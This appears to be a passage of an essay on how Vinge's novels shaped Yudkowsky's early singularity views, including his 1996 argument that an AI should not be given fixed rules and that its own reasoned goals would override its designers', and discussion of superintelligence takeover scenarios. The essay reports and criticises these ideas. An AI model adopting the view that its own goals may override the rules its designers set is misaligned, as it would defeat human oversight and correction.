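In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky recalled borrowing Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* from a library. On page 47 he read that creating greater intelligences would bring history to a point where "extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". He thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. The *Principles* quotes the passage again as the place he first met the word "singularity". In it he also wrote that *A Fire Upon the Deep* "flashes future shock", but *True Names* "carries the deep magic".

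This is his own recollection, but he repeated it and had no obvious reason to play down a novel he quoted so freely. Hal Finney had also come across the idea elsewhere. In November 1996 he traced the term to *Marooned in Realtime*, where the singularity is largely the creation of a group mind. Vinge had in fact used the word in 1982, but Finney later confirmed that he had learned the concept from this novel.

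### What the Powers would want

In 1996 Yudkowsky was willing to leave the difficult questions to the Powers. Tim Freeman, a correspondent whose messages he forwarded to the list, worried that nobody knew how to build a stable transhuman society, and wanted to make a singularity as likely as possible even if it came later. In *Interim purpose*, Yudkowsky (1996) replied that the fastest route was also the most likely to succeed, and told him not to worry about stability. He was more certain that the Powers would be ethical than that the sun would rise the next day. He thought they would use people for spare atoms only if people threatened them and human life also had no meaning.

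In the December post, Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind questions its goals and finds that most of them serve some further goal. If it keeps asking, it will look for a goal that justifies itself, and any such goal should be the same for everybody. A mind that has not found this goal yet has a reason to become more intelligent and keep looking. He therefore thought it dangerous to build fixed rules into an AI, because they might interfere with this search.

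The argument's weak step is the assumption that there is something to find and that a mind which found it would have to care. Even if the argument worked, it would not make people safe. Yudkowsky believed that human lives had objective meaning, but he wrote in the same post that if they did not, he had no ethical objection to the Powers grinding everyone up.

In September 1998 Yudkowsky was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but he no longer thought that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". They might do so simply for efficiency, even if people posed no threat. In *Singularity Analysis* he admitted that he had promised ethical Powers without having the faintest idea what "ethical" meant. He thought that what happened to people would depend on whether superintelligences needed their atoms and whether they valued people, and he had no idea about either. He still favoured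 a singularity as soon as possible. He also gave an 85 per cent chance that, at some level of intelligence, a mind's reasoned goals were certain to override any arbitrary goals its designers had given it.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, and that super-ethical meant kindness and love. He now called the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown". By then he was working on Friendly AI, the attempt to design a superintelligence that would be good for people. He later rejected the first belief. In autobiographical essays published in 2008, he described it as a mistake of his youth to think that a superintelligence would discover what was right and act on it. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill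 everyone.

The Blight had little visible part in this. Yudkowsky knew the novel well by November 1996, when he was saying that the Powers would certainly be ethical, so reading about a murderous one had not worried him much. When he changed his mind, he wrote about logic and efficiency without mentioning the Blight. The Zones would also have hidden the problem he came to worry about. Powers in the novel have no use for a planet in the Slow Zone, because they cannot live there. Without the Zones, nothing would stop a mind that wants atoms from taking the ones in people's bodies.

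### The Blight as a warning

More recent readers have made the connection that Yudkowsky did not. During the current AI boom, a commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story* described the opening of *A Fire Upon the Deep* as a failure of caution by researchers who know that ancient archives can be dangerous but think they are browsing safely. The commenter thought that an algorithm made the difference in Vinge's novel, and a huge increase in computing power did in Charles Stross's *Accelerando*.

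Another replied that the Blight can start running only because the archive is in the Low Transcend, where computers can do more. Vinge's text supports both, since the recipes need machines that work nowhere else. The disagreement matters if the novel is read as a warning. On Earth, the nearest equivalent to staying out of the Transcend would be limiting a program's computing power, which helps only if the program needs more than the limit allows.

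A third commenter doubted that the Blight had a clear moral for our world. Most Powers leave lesser minds alone, but the Blight seems to enjoy hurting them even when it gains nothing. It therefore poorly illustrates the danger Yudkowsky described in 1998, in which a mind destroys people without ill will because it has another use for their atoms. The researchers' mistake of running code they do not understand applies to our world better than the Blight's character does.

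The novels also offer comparisons for machines that are not superhuman. *llms through the eyes of vinge* (2026), written after a rereading of all three, describes as uncanny how well they capture working with large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, which Vinge had never seen when he wrote the novels.

The commenter who doubted the Blight's moral also suspected that books like Vinge's had helped create near-messianic believers in the singularity, who read a warning and wanted to build what it warned against. Stross, who joined the discussion, blamed Christianity instead, and thought singularitarians had rebuilt the religion they grew up with. Yudkowsky in 1996 partly fits the commenter's description, since he had read about the Blight and still wanted to reach the singularity as fast as possible, although it was a page in another book that had set him on that course.
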